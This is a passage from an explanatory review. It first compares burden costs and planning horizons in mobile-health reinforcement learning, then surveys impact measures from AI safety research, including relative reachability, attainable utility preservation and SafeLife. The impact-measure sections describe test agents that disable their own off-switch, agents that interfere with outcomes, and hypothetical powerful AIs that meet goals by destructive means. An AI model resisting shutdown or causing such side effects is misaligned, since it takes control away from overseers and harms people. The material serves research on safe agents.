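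Trella and colleagues also worried that a planner might run less reliably than a bandit. The software has to update in time to choose each day's prompts, and the team can't redesign it once a trial has begun. HeartSteps shows that this problem is manageable, since its software solved a small Bellman equation for each participant every night.

### Why a shorter horizon can do better

A planner picks the policy that looks best in its estimated model, and a policy can look best because of errors in the model. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a shorter planning horizon limits this overfitting.

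They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that could be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At a discount factor of zero there is only one such policy, barring ties. The set never shrinks as the discount factor rises, and it eventually contains at least

$$|A|^{|S|-2}$$

policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For 36 states and two actions, that is about 17 billion. With fewer candidates, errors in the model have less chance to promote a bad one.

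In the two-state toothbrushing example, prompting gains 30 seconds from a fresh user and 5 from a tired one. If the discount factor is below 1/6, resting a tired user is never worthwhile, whatever the transition probabilities. Noisy estimates of the transitions therefore can't change the plan, but the planner also can't find the correct schedule, which alternates between prompting and resting.

Jiang and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound. Let γ_eval be the discount factor by which the designers judge the result and γ the smaller one that the planner uses. If the rewards are known and the data contain n samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

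$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward and |Π_γ| the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the bias from looking less far ahead, and it vanishes when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the error from planning with an estimated model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. An intermediate γ therefore tends to be best, and the best value rises as data accumulate.

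The bound is too loose to be useful for choosing γ in practice. With 36 states, 140 samples per state and action, δ = 0.05 and both discount factors at 0.99, it allows a loss of more than 3,000 times R_max, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 times R_max.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and estimated models of them from 50 to 500 steps of data. They judged every policy at a discount factor of 0.99, but the best discount factor for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated this pattern.

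Trella and colleagues cite this work in support of using a bandit, which amounts to planning with a discount factor of zero. The work supports a short horizon, but the best discount factor in its experiments was well above zero. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to a horizon of only two steps, and in the toothbrushing example any value above 0.2 is enough to find the right schedule.

Oralytics is much noisier than the random MDPs, however. In the random MDPs, the rewards of the two actions differed by about 0.33 on average and the noise was 0.1. In Oralytics, the effect is 10 seconds and the noise is 60. For comparing immediate rewards, one observation in the random MDPs was therefore as informative as about 400 in Oralytics. The best discount factor for Oralytics could well be close to zero, but its simulations can't confirm this because they included only bandits.

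A team with earlier data can choose the discount factor by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and judging the resulting policies on the rest. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, this came close to the best fixed discount factor at every sample size. They warn that a small validation set can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

### What a low discount factor assumes

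*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a lower discount factor as a way of simplifying the estimated transitions. Planning at γ gives the same decisions as planning at γ_eval with each estimated row of transition probabilities P̂ replaced by

$$\tilde P = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\,\hat P + \Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\Big)\,u$$

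where u is one fixed distribution for all states and actions. The part with u adds the same amount to every option, so it drops out of every comparison. With γ = 0.5 and γ_eval = 0.99, the planner gives about half of the weight to the data and half to the assumption that actions don't affect what happens next. A bandit gives all the weight to that assumption.

A bandit assumes that actions don't affect later states, which is a strange assumption for a team that expects prompts to tire people. The cost term keeps the bandit's low variance but replaces this assumption with a more specific belief about when harm occurs. Knowledge of the dynamics can also justify a longer planning horizon. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon grew longer with more data, and also with more weight on an accurate prior model of the transitions.

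How much bias a short horizon causes depends on how strongly actions affect the next state. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, build on an existing measure of this called the action variation:

$$\delta_M = \max_{s,a,a'} \sum_{s'} \big|\,p(s'\mid s,a) - p(s'\mid s,a')\,\big|$$

This measure of the action's influence on the next state ranges from 0, where a bandit is safe, to 2. In the toothbrushing example it is 2, because the action fully determines the next state. If a prompt only made tiredness more likely, then at a discount factor of 0.9, looking ahead would change the decision only if the prompt raised the chance of tiredness by more than 5/(0.9 × 25), or about 22 percentage points. Below that, a bandit without a cost term is optimal.

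Lefebvre and Durand also find some support for shorter horizons when the agent can't observe part of the state, such as how weary a user is. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that lowering the discount factor helps most when data are scarce, cover the situations evenly, and come from a system whose starting state affects it for a long time. Oralytics meets the first condition but not the second, because its data cover high dosages poorly.

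### A ten-parameter model of engagement

Pulick and colleagues avoid the long list of transition probabilities by assuming that one number, the patient's *engagement state* x, carries all the delayed effects. Each day the app recommends one treatment or none, and the patient follows the recommendation or doesn't. Engagement then changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b_i\,u_t + c_i\,d_t + w_t$$

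Here u is 1 if the app recommended treatment i, d is 1 if the patient followed it, and w is random noise. The persistence a, between 0 and 1, is the share of today's engagement that carries over to tomorrow. The effect of being asked is b, which is negative if requests are a burden. The effect of following the advice is c, which is positive if success motivates the patient and negative if the treatment is tiring. The chance that the patient follows a recommendation is

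$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_t+\mu_i)}}$$

where μ reflects how easy the treatment is to follow. Three treatments need one a and three each of b, c and μ, for a total of ten parameters. That is fewer than the Oralytics bandit has, partly because this model ignores context such as the time of day.

The model, unlike a dosage, distinguishes prompts that the patient followed from prompts that they ignored. With the invented values a = 0.5, b = −0.6, c = 0.4 and μ = −0.5, a patient with zero engagement follows a prompt 38% of the time. Without noise, their chance of following another prompt the next day is 33% if they followed the first and 25% if they ignored it.

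Prompting this patient every day can still be right. The table below replaces random outcomes with their averages and shows where three schedules settle. The last schedule alternates the prompt with a motivating message that gives no reward itself and adds no burden (μ = 0, b = 0), but raises engagement by 1 when the patient follows it.

| Schedule | Chance of following a prompt | Prompts followed per day |
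|---|---|---|
| Prompt every day | 17% | 0.17 |
| Alternate prompt and rest | 31% | 0.15 |
| Alternate prompt and motivating message | 45% | 0.22 |

Prompting the patient every day cuts their response by more than half, but skipping the prompt every other day still loses more than it gains. Planning is worthwhile only when the app has a better use for the days between prompts.

### How UCB-BOLD plans

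The planning algorithm, UCB-BOLD, learns the ten parameters separately for each patient. It estimates a, b and c by a form of linear regression of tomorrow's engagement on today's data, and μ by maximum likelihood. It calculates how uncertain each estimate is and adds a bonus to the reward of actions whose effects are still unclear. With these estimates and bonuses, it solves the Bellman equation on a grid of engagement levels. It follows the resulting plan until it has substantially more data, then re-estimates the parameters and plans again.

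The designers set the rewards, giving a known value to each treatment the patient follows and, optionally, a penalty when engagement is low. An exploration bonus makes the algorithm try uncertain treatments while they might still be best, and it shrinks as the estimates improve.

Pulick and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. They also prove that a policy with enough random choices can recover the parameters, with errors that shrink as one over the square root of the number of days. These results describe long-run behaviour. With the parameter ranges in their experiments, the guarantee for parameter recovery applies only after more than 10^50 days. They acknowledge that their theoretical constants are loose, and they scaled down the bonuses to make the algorithm work well. Evidence that the algorithm learns within months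 therefore has to come from simulation.

### The tests on simulated patients

Pulick and colleagues fitted their model to data from a trial with 16 office workers that lasted up to four working weeks, then drew 100 synthetic patients from the fitted model. Every hour of the working day, the trial's software chose at random between no message, a prompt to stand and a prompt to take a short walk. In the fitted model, both prompts tended to lower engagement, the walking prompt more so, and acting on either tended to raise it.

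They added a third treatment, a motivating message like the one in the table above, and varied its strength over four levels, including zero. They also varied the value of the second prompt relative to the first, for 16 settings in all. The main test ran for 730 days with a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a horizon of five days.

The table compares UCB-BOLD with a one-step learner called GLM-Bandit, fixed policies that always gave the same prompt, and two versions of Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action directly from experience, without a model of the dynamics. Each value in the table is the median, across the 16 settings, of a method's average regret among its worst-served patients. A regret of 0 matches the optimal policy, and 1 is about the result of choosing at random.

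| Method | Worst 50% | Worst 25% | Worst 10% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-BOLD | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Q-learning, smooth approximation | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Q-learning, tiles | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| GLM-Bandit (one step) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Always the second prompt | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Always the first prompt | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.20 |

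UCB-BOLD's tail regret was two to three times lower than that of the next best method, always one of the Q-learners. It was about three times lower than the one-step learner's. For its worst-served 5% of patients, the one-step learner was only slightly better than chance.

Planning made little difference for many other patients. Fixed or one-step policies typically served 30 to 40% of them well, and up to about half in some settings, because a single prompt was best for these patients at nearly every level of engagement.

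The results over 180 days were similar, except that the Q-learners fell further behind. In Oralytics, each user has 140 decisions. About that many may be enough to learn a person's dynamics without pooling data across users, if the model has the right form and engagement is visible.

Pulick and colleagues also varied the discount factor from 0 to 0.98. The one-step learner did well at low values, but UCB-BOLD overtook it as the discount factor rose and gave later outcomes more weight. UCB-BOLD's lead also grew when they added a penalty for low engagement.

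### What the comparison leaves out

GLM-Bandit had no cost term for burden, so these tests compare a planner with an uncorrected one-step learner. Resting and sending the motivating message earn no immediate reward, while a prompt always has a positive expected reward, so the one-step learner sends a prompt every day for two years, whatever it learns about the patient.

Much of the planner's advantage probably comes from the motivating message, which the office workers' trial didn't include. The one-step learner's worst results got worse as the message got stronger. In the setting where the message had no effect and the second prompt was worth twice the first, the one-step learner had lower median regret than UCB-BOLD, but its results varied far more between patients.

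A one-step learner with well-chosen costs would be a better benchmark, and *BOTS* (Karine, 2024) gives some reason to expect it to do well. The method adds an adjustable bias for each action to a bandit's estimate of immediate reward. In a simulated health intervention, it got significantly more reward than an ordinary bandit and needed far fewer episodes than standard full reinforcement learning methods. None of those methods used a compact model like the one in UCB-BOLD, so the result doesn't show whether such a model would do better or worse than the adjustable biases.

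Costs are harder to set by hand when there are more actions. The designer has to specify one number in each state if there are two actions, but three if there are four, as in these simulations, because each action can have a different effect on the future. A penalty on the two prompts alone would make the learner indifferent between resting and motivating the patient, so the designer would also have to penalise resting. Pulick and colleagues tuned the Q-learners on a separate group of 50 simulated patients, and could have used the same group to tune a set of costs.

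The planner also received each patient's exact engagement every day. The authors suggest that an app could collect this through daily check-ins, but the original trial didn't measure engagement, so they had to infer it when fitting the model. Real answers would contain errors and gaps. Suppose a patient has a persistence of 0.5, and the error in each answer is as large as the random daily change in engagement. If we ignore the effects of treatment, a regression on these answers would estimate the persistence at about 0.29. The planner would then underestimate how long burden lasts and send too many prompts. Zhao recommends testing engagement policies with missing responses, which these simulations didn't include.

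Finally, the simulated patients follow the same equations that UCB-BOLD assumes. A similar flaw in the first Oralytics simulations favoured the cost term instead. Pulick and colleagues say they used the trial to generate plausible patients, not to test their model against alternatives. Because the trial had only 16 people, some of the variety among the 100 simulated patients reflects uncertainty about the parameters rather than real differences between people, so the share who benefit from planning is also uncertain. The team also applied dynamics fitted to hourly prompts to daily recommendations, and they note that engagement may persist more or less strongly from day to day.

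A fairer test would tune the one-step learner's costs, add errors to the engagement scores, and include patients who tire differently, such as suddenly once they pass a threshold. The planner might still perform better, but probably by a smaller margin.

### Conditions that favour each approach

A full model is worth more when the effects of an action last a long time and the designers care about distant outcomes. Treatment for addiction can continue for months or years, and losing a patient early is harmful, so Pulick and colleagues have a good case for using one. In a ten-week study where people recover from a prompt within days, a fixed penalty causes less error.

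Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, point out that there is little guidance in mobile health on choosing a discount factor, which sets how much later outcomes count. They avoid the choice by using data from a completed randomised trial to estimate the end-of-study outcome that each candidate policy would have produced. This captures delayed effects without a model of the dynamics or a cost term, but it needs a lot of data when there are many decisions. The basic method gives more weight to participants whose random prompts happen to match what the candidate policy would have done. If the trial prompted with probability 0.5 and the candidate would prompt with probability 0.3, then after 140 decisions the weights vary so much that the effective number of participants is the actual number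 divided by about a billion. Wolf and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping early decisions close to what the trial did, which introduces some bias.

Noisier data strengthen the case for a cost term over a full model. Before a study, a team can check whether its data could reveal the delayed effect it expects. In Oralytics, one user's data are far too noisy to show how a prompt's effect changes with dosage, so fitting a separate model for each user isn't feasible. A model shared across users, with a few parameters for dosage, might work if prompts have a large enough effect.

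Being able to observe people's state helps both approaches, but it helps the full model more. If people report their engagement reliably, a planner can respond to each person's condition and learn how quickly they recover. If the software records only prompts and outcomes, it has to infer weariness from noisy behaviour, and a simple count of recent prompts may do almost as well.

Large differences between people are a reason to use individual models, provided each person supplies enough data. A fixed cost applies the same thresholds to everyone, and pooling the data doesn't change that. Gazi and colleagues describe partial pooling as a compromise, in which each person's estimates start near the group average and move away from it as that person's data accumulate.

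The choice may depend most on what the designers know about the harm. They need to know roughly when it begins and how it compares with the immediate benefit to set a cost. A model like the one in UCB-BOLD requires them to know what form the dynamics take, but the data can show whether prompts tire people or motivate them. A team without either kind of knowledge should start with a trial that sends prompts at random, as the HeartSteps team did before designing its learner.

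## How do impact measures penalise side effects that no designer listed?

The cost term and the engagement model both start from a specific harm that someone has identified, which is that prompts tire people. Impact measures, which AI safety researchers designed for unlisted harms, penalise change in general.

### Why a list of harms is never complete

The box-moving robot has no reason to spare the vase or anything else in the room. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, argue that this problem grows with the power of the agent. A weak AI told to filter spam will probably filter spam, but a very powerful one could meet the same goal by shutting down the internet. If told to cure a person's cancer, it could kill her and destroy every cell in her body. The designer can add a clause against killing people, but a more powerful AI has more ways to do harm,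 so the clauses soon have to cover imprisonment, lost happiness, lost freedom and so on.

Amodei and colleagues give two reasons why a general penalty might work better than a list. First, side effects are similar across tasks. Knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning, so a penalty that works for one task may work for another. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better. The second reason is weaker when designers want to change the present state, as with people who skip half their brushing sessions.

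### Task reward minus a weighted deviation

Most impact measures alter the reward in the same way:

$$r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1})$$

Here r is the task reward, d measures how far the new state deviates from a baseline state b, and the weight λ sets how much that deviation counts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses this form to separate the design choices of baseline, deviation measure and weight. Armstrong and Levinstein's version also caps the task score but not the penalty, so no amount of success can outweigh a very large impact.

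*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues for subtracting a penalty instead of forbidding irreversible actions. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a strict ban would stop it from doing its job. With a suitable penalty, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

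Impact measures subtract a penalty from the reward, as Oralytics does, but it is harder to tell whether an impact penalty has worked. A broken vase, unlike a worn-out user, never lowers the task reward, so experimenters have to keep a separate score that the agent doesn't see.

### Three baselines

With the *starting-state* baseline, b is the state in which the agent began. This needs no predictions, but it penalises the agent for every change, including changes other people make. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this behaviour *interference*.

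The *inaction* baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalised for it. Armstrong and Levinstein use a stricter version, a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. They suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it, so that this world has a real probability.

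*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline. This baseline is what would have happened from the agent's previous state if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action.

| Baseline | What the designer or agent has to work out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing | Penalises changes that others make |
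| Inaction | The whole history of a world without the agent's actions | Can lead the agent to undo its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | What one step of doing nothing would lead to | Can miss harm that arrives later |

The baseline also determines how often the measure penalises the agent for the same damage. Under the first two baselines, it penalises the agent at every step for as long as the deviation lasts. Under stepwise inaction, it does so once, because by the next step the damage is already part of the previous state.

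Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, describe another way to avoid repeated charges. The agent pays only for the change in deviation from one step to the next:

$$\gamma\, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) - d(s_t, b_t)$$

As in potential-based reward shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so only the deviation at the end of the task remains. The agent can therefore cause side effects along the way without a net penalty if it undoes them before the task ends. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks this last term to zero, so the penalty does not affect which policy is best.

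### From distance to lost options

The most direct way to measure deviation is to compare the two states feature by feature. Armstrong and Levinstein propose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let V be the list of their values, X the event that someone turns the AI on, and ¬X the event that nobody does. The penalty is then the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any set of values:

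$$\max_{V}\, \big|P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X)\big|$$

Some researchers propose penalising changes in a very large number of quantities, hoping that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing at least one of them. But the physical size of a change does not determine its importance. In an example that Naiff and Goel discuss, an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would count as trivial in comparison.

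Later measures compare what is still *possible* in the two states. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$\text{reach}(x, y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x,y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. If γ_r is 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

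*Unreachability* is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state:

$$d_{\text{UR}} = 1 - \text{reach}(s_t, b_t)$$

Any irreversible action brings the penalty to its maximum of 1, so an agent is penalised as much for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible action then has no reason to avoid others.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed to fix this, averages the loss over all states in the set S:

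$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(b_t, s) - \text{reach}(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

The comparison goes state by state because a measure of the agent's total control would miss a swap, in which the agent destroys one option and creates another. Amodei and colleagues found a further problem with *empowerment*, an information-theoretic measure of such control. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the agent can only press it or not press it.

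### Auxiliary rewards and future tasks

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies N auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward that the agent could expect to collect if it took action a now and then pursued only that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty in *Conservative Agency* is

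$$d_{\text{AUP}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The denominator makes the penalty a share of what the agent could otherwise attain, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Turner and colleagues found that an impact measure can penalise side effects no designer listed using only randomly generated rewards. They attribute this to many goals depending on the same things. For example, spilled paint hampers every goal that requires a clean floor, so an agent that keeps a range of arbitrary goals attainable will often protect the one its designers forgot to specify.

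AUP penalises gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. Penalising gains discourages the agent from disabling its own off-switch. An agent that does this can pursue almost every goal better than one that is about to shut down, so a measure that counts only losses would not penalise it. However, AUP also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure from a simple story. After the current task, someone may ask the agent to do another one in the same place, so it should leave that place usable. The agent gets a bonus for being able to do the next task:

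$$\lambda\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\gamma^{\max\left(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(b_t)\right)}\Big]$$

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i, and N_i is the number of steps to that goal by the best route. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if each step had a small chance of being the last.

The maximum in the exponent prevents interference. A simpler version of the bonus uses only N_i(s_t), and the agent then tries to preserve every option, including those that would be lost if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two states, where an agent that does nothing moves permanently from the first to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent stays in the first state unless the second is at least 100 times as likely to be its next goal. With the maximum, a goal that is unreachable in the baseline adds nothing to the bonus,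 so the agent has no incentive to keep it reachable.

If nothing in the world is random, this bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. When goal i is n steps from the agent's state and n′ steps from the baseline, the agent loses

$$\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n, n')} = \max\big(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\; 0\big)$$

which is the term for that state in the relative-reachability formula.

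### An act that closes off four of ten states

Suppose a room has ten possible states, and the agent could reach all of them if it did nothing now. It smashes a vase instead, which closes off the four states in which the vase is intact. With γ_r = 1, each of those four loses a reachability of 1 and the other six lose nothing:

$$d_{\text{RR}} = \frac{4 \times (1 - 0) + 6 \times (1 - 1)}{10} = 0.4$$

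For comparison, here are the penalties for other irreversible acts in the same room:

| States closed off | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 |

If a task requires an action that closes off one state, and a shortcut would close off four, an unreachability penalty does not discourage the shortcut. Relative reachability increases the penalty for the shortcut by 0.3λ. The future-tasks bonus also discourages the shortcut. With ten equally likely goals and a discount factor close to 1, an agent that takes the shortcut loses four tenths of the bonus.

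When γ_r is below 1, the penalty also increases if an act makes a state slower to reach. If γ_r is 0.9 and an act lengthens the route to a state from two steps to four, the reachability of that state falls from 0.81 to about 0.66, which adds 0.015 to the average.

The figure of 0.4 depends on how the designer describes the room. If the description lumps the four intact-vase states together, there are only seven states, the agent can no longer reach one of them, and the penalty drops to 0.14. The penalty also depends on the baseline. If the damage lasts for 20 steps, the penalty is applied once under stepwise inaction, for a total of 0.4, but at every step under the inaction baseline, for a total of 8. A weight that suits one baseline may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

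### Tests in small grids

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these measures in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. Each gridworld tests for one kind of bad behaviour.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compared every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures. They trained the agents for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs.

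| World | Bad behaviour | Which penalties led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish off the belt | Relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase on a belt | Rescuing the vase for the reward, then putting it back to break | Most measures with the inaction baseline |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner, where it stays stuck | Unreachability with every baseline |

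Relative reachability and attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Unreachability passed the Sushi test only because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

These results are better than a designer should expect in practice. For each penalty and each world, the team tried eight weights and kept the one with the best hidden score, which included the side effect. This showed that a good weight exists, but a designer who didn't know about the side effect couldn't have found it that way.

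Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds, including one in which the agent could disable its off-switch before it reached its goal. AUP passed all five when it had a perfect model of the world, which let it look nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed only the off-switch test. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed three. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better result to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices. The results support those two choices, but they don't show that measuring side effects with auxiliary rewards is better than measuring them with reachable states.

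The agents in the main comparison had 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. If the values of different goals were unrelated, an agent would probably need a very large number of random rewards before one happened to protect the right thing.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues set the weight in a way that a real designer could copy. They used the largest weight that still let the agent do its task, which requires no knowledge of the side effect. They also added a puzzle called Soko-coin, in which the agent collects coins and can save time by shoving boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of bad behaviours per episode. (The vase in this paper stands on the shortest path to the goal, not on a belt.)

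| Method | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks with a baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

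Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start loses that reward when it collects the first coin. It then has no reason to avoid disturbing the boxes. The future-tasks agent goes around the boxes because a later task might involve moving one.

The bottom row is the most relevant to larger problems. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, so a neural network had to estimate how reachable each goal was. With these estimates, side effects fell by about two thirds, compared with 88% in the simple vase world.

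### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect the reward, but a hidden score measures how much the agent disturbs them. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which create new yellow cells at random.

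The score compares the green cells at the end with those in a run without the agent. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the cells to turn one pattern into the other. Because the world can be chaotic, the score averages over 1,000 later states of each run.

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and tried a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. Each entry gives the share of the task completed, then the damage to green patterns as a share of the possible maximum.

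| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 48%, 0.35 | 42%, 0.21 | 26%, 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 76%, 0.27 | 70%, 0.19 | 49%, 0.12 |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 48%, 0.27 | 29%, 0.23 | 3%, 0.07 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 76%, 0.28 | 29%, 0.10 | 1%, 0.01 |

In the static levels, the penalty prevents some damage but moderately reduces task performance. In levels with spawners, it mostly stops the agent from doing its task and causes large-scale interference. In the removal task with spawners, a penalty of only 0.5 raised the damage to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state.

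A 26 × 26 board on which each cell is either alive or dead has 2⁶⁷⁶ possible arrangements, too many to calculate reachability between every pair. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) showed that AUP can still run on such a board with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data, then learned to reduce each view of the board to one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximise this arbitrary number, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task itself with the AUP penalty.

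| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

Episode length affects these figures, since an agent that finishes sooner has less time to do damage. With spawners, AUP's episodes were 67% as long as PPO's, so its total damage, 39% of PPO's, works out to about 58% per step. With more green cells, AUP's episodes were longer than PPO's, at about 780 steps to 472, so it did 63% as much damage in total but only about 38% as much per step.

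An agent penalised for distance from the starting state protected green patterns at least as well as AUP in the three static tasks, but earned less reward. In the task with spawners, it wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is therefore clearest when the environment changes on its own.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In separate runs on the easy levels, AUP with its default settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many, and its performance varied with the randomly generated levels. In the main comparison, the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although more rewards had helped in the small grids. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain this difference, which makes it hard to predict how AUP would behave in a new setting.

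### What has followed

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the agents were small networks that learned a single game. Later work has kept parts of the method. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also moved from simple grids to SafeLife. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that uses the stepwise baseline and several value functions. Unlike an AUP agent, it is penalised only when its action lowers those values.

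*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP to language-model agents. The penalty is still a sum of absolute differences between the values of an action and those of a cautious action, but scores from any evaluator, such as a smaller model, replace the auxiliary values. This avoids solving a separate planning problem for every auxiliary reward.

Other recent work focuses more directly on whether someone could undo an action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability, sorts agents' actions into reversibility classes. *POLAR* (2026) scores calls to software tools from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full score, a call that the agent can only compensate for loses some of it, and a call that permanently uses something up scores 0. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a common standard for connecting models to tools.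 The standard lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory.

Such labels require a list, which impact measures were meant to avoid. But this list only has to cover the agent's tools, not every possible harm, so someone can finish it.

### What each penalty requires

A burden cost like the one in Oralytics takes almost no computation, but someone has to name the harm in advance. Impact measures can penalise harms that nobody named, but they take more computation. Every method in the table also needs a weight.

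| Penalty | Supplied by the designer | Computed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Burden cost | The harm, and when it is likely | Two running averages |
| Distance from the start | A list of features to compare | Nothing |
| Unreachability | A baseline | Routes back to the baseline state |
| Relative reachability | A baseline and a list of states | Reachability between all pairs of states |
| AUP | An action that counts as doing nothing, and auxiliary rewards | A long-run value for each action under each reward |
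| Future tasks | A baseline and a distribution of goals | Steps to each goal from the agent's state and from the baseline |

With the 36 states from the earlier sketch of Oralytics, relative reachability involves 1,296 pairs of states and AUP with five auxiliary rewards involves 360 values, both far more than the 15 weights the app's learner had to estimate. In SafeLife, AUP's networks made the computation practical, and a training run took eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six for PPO.

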